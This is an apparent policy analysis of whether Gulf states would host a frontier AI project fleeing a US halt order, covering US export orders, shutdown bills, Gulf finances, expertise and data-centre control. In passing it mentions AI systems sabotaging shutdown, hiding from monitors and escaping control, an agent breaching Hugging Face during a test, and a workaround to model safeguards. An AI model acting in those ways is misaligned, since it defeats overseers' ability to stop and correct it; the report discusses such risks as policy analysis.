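# Would the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar Shelter an AI Project Fleeing a US Halt?

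## The choice and who would make it

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar are Gulf monarchies that invest part of their oil and gas income in artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at any given time, comes mostly from a handful of US companies. Since the summer of 2026, some members of Congress and the head of at least one of those companies have called for a federal power to stop frontier AI work. A company that Washington stopped might try to carry on in another country. The three Gulf states are obvious candidates because they have capital, energy and data centres, but their reliance on the United States for the chips in those data centres, and for much else, would complicate such a move.

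Suppose that a federal agency orders a laboratory in San Francisco to stop training its newest model. Some of the senior staff think the order is wrong, or expect a rival to overtake them, and they ask a contact in Abu Dhabi, Riyadh or Doha whether they can continue the work there. They may bring the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run the model, or they may bring only what they know. A *halt order* is a binding government instruction to stop training or running a frontier AI system. A *fleeing project* is a company or team that takes its model and know-how abroad to continue the halted work. The *host state* is the country that takes it in, and it gives *shelter* when it knowingly lets the work continue by providing premises, computing power, money or legal protection. A Gulf government has not given shelter if a data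 centre in its country unwittingly rents machines to a customer using a false name.

No known public record shows a Gulf government offering a home to a halted laboratory, or a laboratory asking for one, but any such approach would be private, so the lack of a record is weak evidence that none has been made. Some laboratories already have business ties to the Gulf. Soliman (2026) reports in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, a primer for the Middle East Institute in Washington, that Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and the Emirati investment firm MGX have both invested in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. OpenAI is a partner of the Emirati company G42 in Stargate, a large data-centre campus under construction in Abu Dhabi. Senior people at xAI and OpenAI would therefore know whom to contact in the Gulf.

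### What a halt could be in law

As of early December 2026, no federal statute expressly empowers an official to halt the training of an AI model. The closest precedent is an export control order. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to block all foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had launched days before. The ban covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available, the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes. The government seems to have been worried about a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use in finding software vulnerabilities. A week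 later, the commentator thezvi wrote in *AI #173* that officials would let Fable 5 return once Anthropic had fixed the problem, which he thought was impossible.

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the most likely basis is the 2018 export-control statute, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Officials have used these notices, called "is-informed" letters, fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor exports to China. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog expresses doubt that the power extends that far. US rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but the letter named the models and no particular output. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the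 Commerce office that runs export controls, has also held that potential access alone is not a release.

That doubt would do little to help a fleeing project, because it concerns foreigners who use a model that stays where it is. Sending the weights abroad is much more clearly an export. The website All Things How, a weak source on a point of law, reports that the June order also required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the two models. If so, carrying Fable 5 to Abu Dhabi without a licence would have broken the order. The order left Anthropic free to train other models, so it was not a general halt. But it shows that Washington can take a frontier system out of use within hours and without a new law. The office issuing such an order would also be the one that licenses advanced chips for the Gulf.

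The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 U.S. House bill now before Congress, would create an explicit power to shut down AI systems. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical means to stop their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after a "covered incident". Such incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, concealment from a monitoring mechanism, and loss of control, meaning that a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Fines would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency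 order.

The bill covers a system only if it took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices, and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A model still in the laboratory has earned nothing, so the bill as drafted would miss the kind of system a fleeing project is most likely to be building, unless the Secretary used the power to redefine the terms by rule. The bill has a related gap for incidents that begin inside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the event that prompted the bill, a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by an agent built on OpenAI models, began in an internal test with an unreleased model.

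The list of things the Secretary may order covers inference (running a finished model), user access and complete shutdown, but does not mention training. The list is open-ended, so a Secretary could try to go further, but as written, a company under such an order could start training a successor in Texas without moving to Riyadh. The bill also has no clause on work that moves abroad. Investigators could operate outside the United States only "consistent with applicable law", which in a Gulf capital would in practice require the host government's consent. The penalties apply to companies, so a researcher who resigned and flew to Doha would face none under this bill. The bill also requires the company to preserve the weights of whatever it shuts down, which both investigators and anyone hoping to restart the system elsewhere would need.

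Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and Lieu wanted it passed before the present Congress ends on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, he or another member will have to introduce it again.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. Both are in committee. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, the House version would stop work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. An operation is a single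 arithmetic step, and the European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that may pose systemic risk. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one not yet released. Superintelligence would be permanently illegal. The Act defines it as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face 20 years in prison, and others a ten-year exclusion from the industry.

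Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the bill would direct the US government to seek international agreements against developing superintelligence anywhere. It is less clear whether the bill's prison terms would apply to an American engineer working in Abu Dhabi. US courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, and The Standard's report on the penalties mentions no such provision.

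The projects seeking a host would be very different under the two bills. An order under H.R. 9917 would apply to one company after one incident, and its staff would be free to leave. The Sanders–Casar pause would stop every large US developer on the same day. Several teams might then look for a host at once, and some of their members might risk prison if the law applied abroad.

The industry's own proposal lies between these. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking Congress to give the government authority to halt the development of models too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, and to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. The Argentine newspaper La Nación, in *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, describes the authority as a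 power to block the training or deployment of models above set capability thresholds if matching safeguards are missing. That power would clearly cover training, unlike the one in H.R. 9917. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also calls stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His proposal is limited to particular models and so far exists only as an essay. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* he notes that the one federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would have narrowed the government's ability to block dangerous models.

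Even so, a chief executive who has publicly asked for a power to halt is unlikely to defy a halt. Anthropic also became a listed company in November, with shareholders and assets that cannot quietly move abroad. A dissenting team is more likely to flee than a whole leading laboratory.

The White House stands in the way of any such statute. Executive Order 14409, as The Standard summarises it, rejects "overly burdensome" regulation and rules out mandatory licensing before release, though it includes measures on national security risks. The November elections gave Democrats at least 250 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate, by the count of Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favours stronger rules. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin thinks it would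 be hard to get that many votes for strong rules at today's level of concern. He sees some signs of a supermajority for kill switches, and thinks another shock on the scale of the Hugging Face breach could create one for other strong rules.

Those odds are for legislation. President Trump's administration opposes a standing power to halt AI, but it issued the June order and could issue another without Congress. Over the next two years, another such order, aimed at named models and justified by national security, looks more likely than a general pause. A Gulf ruler who sheltered the targeted project would then be defying the president's own decision and could not blame the halt on a hostile Congress.

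### Washington alone, with allies, or with China

How many governments join a halt matters to a host at least as much as the halt's legal form. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to slow AI within the United States before slowing it internationally, even though its own long-term plan puts international coordination first. If the United States did act first, fleeing would make most sense during the period when American laboratories had to stop and others did not.

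If Washington alone ordered a halt, a host would break no promise of its own by sheltering the project. It could argue that the work was lawful on its soil and that Chinese developers were continuing anyway. American opponents of the halt would make the same argument, and some might prefer a project in Abu Dhabi to a lead for Beijing. This would weaken the political case for punishing the host, although Washington would still have all its practical means of doing so. The host would also have bargaining power. Soliman judges that the Gulf states could viably pursue their AI ambitions even without the United States, along "a longer, more complex pathway involving Beijing".

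If allies joined the US, the host would lose most of its Western substitutes for what Washington might withhold. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, a Dutch company makes the machines that print them, and a Gulf fund no longer welcome in New York would naturally move its money to London or another European capital. The host could also less easily present its choice as a disagreement with one administration. It could still turn to China, but that would mean a much deeper break with the West.

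A halt that China joined would close that route too, leaving the host with no great power to turn to. The two governments could agree to limit the size of training runs and track the chips needed for large ones, and a Gulf data centre full of those chips would be among the first places their inspectors wanted to see. But the project would be worth more to its host, since it might soon have the most capable system in the world if it kept going while all others stopped. That would tempt a ruler, and it would also give Washington and Beijing a shared reason to act quickly. This kind of halt is the most dangerous to defy and, for now, the least likely. No such agreement exists, though there are calls to prepare for one. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked Washington to build the capacity to pace automated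 AI research through international coordination. The institute recommends using the US–China dialogue on AI to prepare methods of verification.

Much of the resistance to a halt also comes from the worry that China would not join. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reads Amodei as objecting to a pause without China, and considers the American lead large enough to make that worry manageable. A project that fled to the Gulf would matter to this dispute because it would take part of the American lead to a third country that, like China, is not a democracy.

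### The people who would decide

In the UAE, two brothers would make the decision. Mohamed bin Zayed is president of the federation and ruler of Abu Dhabi, the emirate with the most oil. Tahnoon bin Zayed is his national security adviser and chairs both G42 and MGX. G42, founded in 2018, is the technology group at the centre of the country's AI effort, and Core42 is its cloud and computing arm. MGX is an AI infrastructure investment firm that G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala launched in 2024, with a stated scale of $100 billion. A fleeing project would need security clearance, machines and money, and Tahnoon has influence over all three in Abu Dhabi. He could probably arrange shelter with only the president's agreement.

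Power over the choice is even more concentrated in Saudi Arabia. Mohammed bin Salman is crown prince and prime minister, and he chairs the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In May 2025, as Soliman records, he established Humain, a state-owned AI company backed by PIF, which later developed an Arabic language model called ALLaM. His father is still king, but the crown prince's consent would almost certainly be enough on a matter of technology and investment.

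Qatar's emir, Tamim bin Hamad, could work through Qai, a newer company that is to invest in AI infrastructure at home and abroad. The state's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), backs it. The emir would presumably consult his prime minister and the heads of the fund, but he appoints the prime minister and the fund's board. A Boston Consulting Group ranking of AI readiness that Soliman cites puts Qatar in the third of four tiers, behind Saudi Arabia and the UAE in the second.

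This account of who must agree is inferred from who holds which offices and company board seats, since no Gulf ruler has publicly faced the question. It fits how the three states work, because none has a legislature that could block such a decision. A team that asked for shelter could therefore get an answer within days and in secret. But it would have little assurance that the shelter would last, because a ruler who can grant it on his own word can withdraw it the same way, and Washington would need to persuade or threaten only one or two men in each capital. A ruler's consent also would not settle everything, because American companies supply or operate part of the computing power in the Gulf and are subject to US law whatever he decides.

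Each of these men would have to weigh sheltering the project against his country's existing dependence on the United States for chips, defence and finance. Under US export controls, the three states can buy large quantities of the advanced chips that train frontier models only with Washington's permission. US forces and US-made air defences help protect all three from attack. Their sovereign wealth funds invest heavily in Western markets, much of their trade and borrowing is in dollars, and all three peg their currencies to the dollar.

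## What a host state would gain

A ruler would risk those ties only for something his country badly wants and cannot easily get another way. All three governments want an income that will outlast oil and gas, and they hope AI will supply part of it. Soliman calls this a hedge, because the Gulf states expect their money and influence from oil to shrink and are spending today's oil revenue on an industry that might take oil's place.

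### Oil revenue and the plans to replace it

Of the three states, the UAE depends least on oil and gas. They supplied 300 billion of the 564 billion dirhams (53%) that its federal and emirate governments collected in 2024, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s annual review of the economy, *United Arab Emirates 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025). Before the 2026 war, the IMF expected that share to drop to about 32% by 2030. Oil and gas made up 46% of the country's goods exports, or 26% if re-exports of foreign goods are included. The UAE's governments needed an oil price of $48 a barrel to balance their combined budget in 2024, and they sold oil for about $80.

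Saudi Arabia has a harder problem because it still depends heavily on oil. Its non-oil revenue tripled from SR166 billion in 2015 to SR505 billion in 2025, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia projects 2027 budget deficit at 3.6% of GDP* (2026). But that was only 36% of government spending, according to EnterpriseAM's *Saudi deficits set to persist through 2029* (2026), and oil and borrowing covered the rest. Growth rates in Deloitte's *MEcon Monthly May 2026* (2026) imply that oil made up about 80% of the kingdom's goods exports in March 2026, up from 71% a year earlier. The earlier figure is probably closer to normal, because March 2026 was a month of war in which oil sales jumped and other exports fell to their lowest level since 2020.

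Qatar's economy depends mainly on natural gas, which it exports in liquid form (LNG). Oil and gas supplied 88% of government revenue in the third quarter of 2025 (43.4 billion of 49.2 billion riyals), according to official figures in *Katar bütçesi Hürmüz kriziyle ilk 9 ayda 54,3 milyar riyal açık verdi* (2026), a Turkish news report. Qatar exports little else. Gulf Times' *resilience amid the downsides* puts exports other than oil and gas at 5–7% of GDP in Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait.

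The war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026 affected the three states' budgets very differently. Iran struck all six Gulf monarchies, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf, nearly stopped. Qatar suffered most. Its oil and gas revenue in the third quarter was 75% lower than a year before, and by the end of September the government had run a deficit of 54.3 billion riyals (about $14.9 billion), two and a half times what it had planned for the whole year. Iranian attacks also knocked out 17% of its LNG export capacity, and repairs will take three to five years (Maher and Abouhassira, *Qatar budget deficit hits $2.83bln as oil, gas revenue drops*, 2026). The government has responded partly by cutting major capital spending, from 10.3 billion riyals in the first quarter to 6.9 billion in the third (Sky News Arabia,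 *قطر تسجل عجزا 6.25 مليار دولار في الربع الثالث من 2026*, 2026; Asharq Al-Awsat, *العجز المالي في قطر يقفز بـ106 % إلى 5.83 مليار دولار*, 2026). The rating agency Fitch expects Qatar to return to surplus from 2027 as new gas capacity opens, so the squeeze may be short.

Saudi Arabia could pipe much of its oil to the Red Sea, and in July the IMF (2026) found that higher prices had more than made up for the barrels it could not ship. Its finances still worsened. The government expects a 2026 deficit of SR245 billion, up from a budgeted SR165 billion, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia approves $371bn budget as non-oil growth slows* (2026), and plans deficits every year through 2029. The UAE has fared best. In November the IMF raised its forecast for the country's 2026 growth from -3.9% to 0.2%, and it expects public finances to stay strong, according to UA.News' *IMF forecasts UAE economic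 growth of 0.2% in 2026* (2026) and Gulf News' *UAE growth accelerating to 7.3% in 2027 as trade and tourism recover* (2026).

A smaller budget leaves less for speculative projects, but it also makes a second source of income more urgent. In *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, a working paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, Alexander (2026) thinks the war may have strengthened the rulers' commitment to AI, because it showed how exposed their oil and gas income is and how much modern armies use AI. When he wrote, some weeks into the fighting, no Gulf state had announced that it was cancelling an AI project at home.

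All three states have included AI in their national plans for most of a decade. The UAE adopted a National AI Strategy 2031 and appointed the world's first AI minister in 2017, then founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in 2019. Saudi Arabia launched its diversification programme, Vision 2030, in 2016 and set up a data and AI authority under it in 2019. Qatar's own Vision 2030, published in 2008, promised a "knowledge-based" economy, and an AI strategy followed in 2019.

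The economic gains that officials cite come mostly from using AI. The IMF's regional director said in October that continued investment in AI could add about half a percentage point to the UAE's annual growth, according to *IMF forecasts UAE economic growth of 7.7% in 2027* (2026), a report by WAM, the Emirati state news agency. Saudi Aramco, the national oil company, claims $1.8 billion of value from AI-driven technology in 2024, some of it from better maps of its reservoirs. Automation also threatens fewer citizens in the Gulf than elsewhere, because migrants fill most private-sector jobs (99% in Qatar, by Alexander's figures) and governments can make them leave when the work disappears. But a ministry or an oil company can get all these benefits by paying for an American model, without a frontier laboratory in the country.

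Control is a better reason for a Gulf state to want such a project. *Sovereign AI* means computing power and models that a state controls itself, free of another state's orders. The Commerce Department's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed the risk of relying on American models. A Gulf government that had begun to build those models into its intelligence or energy systems would have lost access to them overnight, through no act of its own. No Gulf official is known to have drawn that lesson in public, but it is obvious, and hosting a team able to build such models would be one way to reduce the risk.

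### Power, land and money

Electricity in the Gulf is cheap to produce. Most of it comes from domestic gas, which the governments have traditionally sold to power producers at well below market prices. Renewable power costs even less. In October 2025 Saudi Arabia awarded contracts for a solar plant at 1.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the second-lowest cost on record for solar, and a wind farm at 1.3 cents, the lowest on record for wind. Power for a data centre would cost more than that, since it also has to run on still nights. The UAE is building a 5.2-gigawatt solar plant with a very large battery, due in 2027, that is meant to deliver steady power around the clock. The state energy company first planned to use the plant to make hydrogen but now intends most of its output for data centres. The UAE also has the Gulf's only nuclear plant, which cost less than a third as much per megawatt to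 build as the newest American reactor.

Cheap power would not be enough to attract a fleeing project, though. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, so each cent off the price per kilowatt-hour saves about $88 million a year. Alexander estimates that such a centre costs $10–20 billion or more to build. Even if power were five cents cheaper than in the United States, the yearly saving would be only 2–4% of the construction cost. The region's heat would offset some of that saving, because data centres there draw about 1.8 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers, compared with a world average of 1.54.

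The Gulf states can offer speed. State companies control most of the power supply and can sign long contracts, land is plentiful, and major energy projects can go from plan to operation within a few years. In the United States, local campaigns have blocked or delayed dozens of data centres worth tens of billions of dollars. Such campaigns are unlikely in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, because political protest is rare and data centres do not raise households' subsidised power prices.

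A company planning five years ahead would value all this, but a halted team that wants to resume a training run next month needs machines that are already installed. The state could provide those only by taking them from another user. Quick permits would matter later, once the project had outgrown its first site.

A team that defied a US order would need money immediately, because it would lose its American investors and most of its paying customers, and few private backers elsewhere would fund it. The six Gulf monarchies sent $313 billion of capital abroad in 2024, and a handful of officials can commit large sums quickly. The leading American laboratories already consider this money important. Amodei once objected on ethical grounds to taking money from undemocratic states, but in 2025 he told Anthropic's staff that without Gulf capital it was "substantially harder to stay on the frontier".

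Alexander estimates that 100 megawatts of new capacity would cost at least $1–2 billion. Any of the three states could afford that, even this year, but the UAE could do so most easily. In Qatar the project would compete for money with repairs to the gas plants, and in Saudi Arabia with air defence, after a Houthi strike in November damaged PIF's headquarters tower.

The states can also offer researchers a secure right to stay. The UAE's Golden Visas and Saudi Arabia's Permanent Residency let some foreigners live there without being tied to an employer, and the UAE wants to use the Golden Visa to attract 100,000 coders. For a researcher who might face charges at home, residence would be worth little unless the host also refused to hand him over.

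### The expertise that money has not bought

All three states have built language models. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi makes the Falcon series, which gained an Arabic version and a more capable version, Falcon-H1, in 2025. The UAE has also produced Jais, an Arabic model; K2, from MBZUAI; and a model from G42 for Hindi speakers, who are among the country's largest migrant communities. Saudi Arabia has ALLaM, which according to Alexander began at the kingdom's data and AI authority before Humain took it over. Qatar has Fanar, another Arabic model.

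Many of these models serve languages that the big American companies have neglected. That is a sensible niche for a small laboratory, and it avoids competing directly with the most capable systems. Alexander writes that leading American and Chinese developers, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, are well ahead in many ways.

Gulf institutions' spending also suggests a wide gap between Gulf and American AI. In late 2023 G42 began to cut its ties with Chinese suppliers, largely because it recognised how far ahead American companies were. Gulf funds have since paid heavily for stakes in American laboratories, and would have less reason to if their own laboratories were close behind. This evidence is indirect and cannot show whether the best Gulf model trails the frontier by one year or three. Current scores on the same tests would be a better guide. The size of the gap matters a good deal to a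 ruler weighing shelter, because a state only a year behind could wait instead of taking the project in.

Skilled people are scarcer than machines or money. One index that Alexander cites places the UAE and Saudi Arabia among the top 20 countries for AI talent, but together they have 1.1% of the world's AI workforce. Although large relative to their populations, that share is small for states that hope to lead the field. Both countries are gaining talent. Boston Consulting Group counted 208,000 international moves, of which 6%, or about 12,500, were to the UAE. That was double the UAE's 2024 share and the third-highest share in the world. Saudi Arabia drew about 3%, and more than three times as many people arrived there as left.

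Most of these specialists are foreigners. The two countries have the highest proportions of migrants in their AI workforces, so much of their expertise could leave. After the war began, recruiters reported a sharp fall in technology vacancies and applications. There were also many stories of migrants leaving, though Alexander thought it too early to say how many had gone or whether they would return. As a rough indication of Qatar's appeal to foreign workers, a survey of expatriates ranks it 20th in the world as a place to live and work, behind the UAE in seventh place and Saudi Arabia in twelfth.

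Rankings of this kind count everyone who works in AI, including people who fit existing models into banks and ministries. Far fewer people have run a frontier training effort. They know which data to use and in what order, how to keep many thousands of chips working together for months, how to rescue a run that starts to fail, and how to turn the raw result into a useful product. Laboratories publish little of this. Soliman says that the Gulf funds' stakes give them insight into new technology and create opportunities for its transfer, but the briefings a minority shareholder receives don't explain how to train a frontier model.

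A fleeing team would bring the knowledge of how to build frontier models. Until now, researchers at leading American laboratories have had a good reason to turn down jobs in Abu Dhabi, because the best work was in San Francisco. A halt would remove that reason for anyone who wanted to carry on. Thirty such people might be worth more to MBZUAI or Humain than thousands of newly trained programmers, because they could teach local colleagues and attract others like them. If they also brought their model's weights, the host would have a frontier system to use immediately and the means to build its successor.

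Some of this value could be short-lived. A team of thirty is a fraction of a modern laboratory's staff, and each member may know only one part of the process. The team would fall behind unless it kept getting newer chips. Its members might also go home if Washington lifted the halt and offered an amnesty. The host would then keep only what its own people had learned.

### Does the Gulf want to rival American AI or host it?

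How much this would tempt a ruler depends on what he wants from AI. A fleeing team offers a shortcut to a laboratory that can match the American ones. But if he mainly wants to house and finance American AI, the team offers little that he needs, and sheltering it endangers the business he already has.

Much of the case for the first view comes from Soliman, who writes that the Gulf states want to be "developers and deployers of advanced technology" as well as investors and consumers. He cites the national models, research universities in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia, and a Saudi programme that supports dozens of chip-design firms. At a conference in 2025, Mohammed Alotaibi described a Saudi government goal of building artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human-level ability in all areas, by 2050. The funds also invest in AI developers outside the United States. PIF has backed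 the French developer Mistral through a subsidiary, and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority bought a stake in the Chinese developer MiniMax in January 2026.

None of this requires a break with Washington. A target of 2050 suggests little urgency, given that the heads of American laboratories talk about reaching that level within a few years. Soliman himself expects Gulf ambitions to grow within an American system of chips, software and standards.

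The second view rests on where the Gulf states are putting most of their money and what they plan to sell. Soliman says the UAE's next step is to export computing capacity. In January 2026 G42 launched what it calls digital embassies, data centres where a foreign government can store its records and run its systems under its own law. Humain makes similar offers. These customers want a safe place for sensitive data, and they would hesitate to use a host that the United States might cut off from chips or software updates.

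Geography also favours hosting. Cables through the region carry about a fifth of the world's data, so a model running in the Gulf can answer users in Africa, Central Asia and Eastern Europe faster than one in America or East Asia. The fractions of a second saved matter for translation or a self-driving car, but not for a training run, which is what a halted project would want to continue.

Alexander leans towards this second view. The Gulf governments had strongly advised Washington against the war and resented it, and he expects them to change somewhat how much weight they give to different partners. But he thinks they are unlikely to break with the United States sharply enough to disrupt their AI partnerships with it.

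On present evidence, the Gulf states put hosting American AI companies first, and their effort to build frontier models is much smaller. The American chips, tenants and partners are already there, while the home-built models fill gaps that American companies have left. A ruler can normally pursue both without saying which he prefers, but sheltering a fleeing project would risk the larger business for the sake of the smaller one.

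A very broad halt could change that calculation. Under the Sanders–Casar pause, American companies could keep running the models they had already released, so data centres that serve users would keep their tenants. Capacity meant for training large new models would stand partly idle if its American tenants had to obey the pause abroad too. The host's expensive machines would then earn less than planned, and a fleeing team would want to use them. If the order covered only one company, nearly all the capacity would stay busy, and the Gulf could keep buying models from that company's competitors.

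The UAE could make the best use of such a team because it has a university that specializes in AI, engineers who have built AI models, and enough money to fund a laboratory that has no income. Saudi Arabia needs new industries more but would have to borrow to pay for the project. Qatar has fewer companies and researchers for the team to join, and its government has more urgent uses for its cash for the next year or so.

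## The computing power on Gulf soil and who controls it

Most of the computing power that the Gulf states could offer a fleeing project is still only planned. The Middle East has about 1 gigawatt (GW) of data centres running, 2.2 GW under construction and another 12 GW in planning, according to figures from the property firm JLL cited by EnterpriseAM. Those totals cover the whole region and every kind of data centre, including ones that store bank records or stream films. Only part of the running gigawatt could train a frontier model, and no public figure exists for how much.

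### What is switched on

The largest project is the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, planned at 5 GW. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building for about $30 billion with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase would start operating before the end of the year. In September, Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported that only the first 200 megawatts (MW) were due this year. As of early December, neither G42 nor its partners are known to have announced that those 200 MW are running.

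The other 4 GW are only planned. Since the Iranian strikes the UAE has been reconsidering the single large campus, and four people told Reuters it would probably become a network of data centres across the country. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Spreading the chips across several sites would make them harder to destroy but less useful for training, which is fastest when all the chips share one very fast local network. Several medium-sized sites are better suited to answering users' questions.

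Saudi Arabia's announcements have been bigger than its orders. In May 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply Humain with a first batch of 18,000 GB300 chips, its most advanced at the time, for a planned 500 MW cluster. That November, during the crown prince's visit to Washington, Humain said it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and Elon Musk announced that xAI would develop another 500 MW data centre with Humain. Hours later the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 GB300s each for Humain and G42 (Hancock 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*).

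Humain's latest plan with Nvidia, from October 2026, is for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 MW, which is less than a twentieth of the 600,000 chips. The phases start this quarter, with large deployments from mid-2027. This plan is probably the best guide to what Humain will have installed by next summer. Neither Humain nor xAI is known to have switched on any of the 500 MW that Musk announced.

Qatar started last, and a team that arrived in Doha this month would find few machines able to train its model. On 23 November Washington agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for the country through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) says this is far more than the 35,000 that Saudi Arabia and the UAE each received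 permission to buy last year. But it is a maximum for the next two years, and the data centres that hold the chips will also need power. Humain's plan allows about 3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate 300,000 chips would need over 900 MW, nearly as much as all the data centres now running in the Middle East.

The UAE already has some suitable machines running. Microsoft operates its Azure cloud inside G42's data centres, using advanced chips that the US government approved for export in September 2024. Amazon also has data centres in the country, though Iranian strikes damaged two of them in March. A fleeing project could not simply rent machines from either company, because both are American.

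### Owner, operator and customer

A Gulf company usually owns the building, but an American company often runs the computers inside it. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares four of the largest partnerships on this point. The table below starts from that comparison and adds the projects announced since.

| Project | Stage in early December 2026 | Owner of the site | Who runs the machines | Main users |
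|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's cloud in G42's halls, UAE | Running | G42 | Microsoft | Azure customers, including G42 |
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | Under construction; first 200 MW due by year-end | G42 | OpenAI, Oracle and other US firms | US firms and their customers; UAE agencies and businesses |
| Humain's own data centres, up to 84 MW | First phase due this quarter | Humain | Humain | Saudi government, industry and universities |
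| Amazon–Humain "AI Zone", Saudi Arabia | Announced | Not public | Amazon runs the cloud | Humain and other cloud customers |
| xAI–Humain data centre, 500 MW | Announced | Not public | Not public | Presumably xAI |
| Qai's share, up to 100,000 chips | Approved in November | Presumably Qai | Presumably Qai | Not public |
| US companies in Qatar, up to 200,000 chips | Approved in November | US companies, according to The Wall Street Journal | US companies | Their customers |

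A US halt would bind the American operators directly. Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Amazon have their executives and most of their assets in the United States, so Washington can punish them at home for what they do in Abu Dhabi. If it ordered OpenAI to stop training a model, OpenAI would have to stop in Stargate UAE as well as in Texas, or risk penalties on its whole business. Anthropic's quick compliance with the June order suggests OpenAI would not hold out for long. An American cloud company would also have strong reason to turn away a customer whose work Washington had halted.

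A host could respond by seizing a hall. It would control the police, the building and the power supply, and Chavez warns that sovereignty over physical assets "may ultimately override U.S. influence over them". But the operator holds the passwords and encryption keys and could lock the machines from abroad before its staff left, which would leave the host without a working computer. Microsoft has also considered a "vault-within-a-vault" design for the UAE, which would isolate the chips and model weights, physically and in software, from the rest of G42's data centre. Engineers might be able to wipe the machines and start again, but that could take weeks or months, and some cloud servers accept only software that their maker has signed. The host would also have publicly robbed one of its main American partners. Seizure therefore looks like a last resort for a government that had already decided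 to break with Washington.

American companies will control most of the computing power planned for the UAE and Qatar. Under a preliminary US–UAE agreement, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with 400,000 going to American firms and 100,000 to G42. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described the Abu Dhabi campus's computing power as "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". (Hyperscalers are the biggest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon.) In Qatar, two-thirds of the approved chips are for American operators.

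Saudi Arabia has published no such split. Humain is to own and run its Nvidia data centres by itself, which Chavez judges gives the host more autonomy than the other three arrangements he examined. Saudi Arabia may therefore control a larger share of its machines than the UAE does, although the UAE should have more machines in total.

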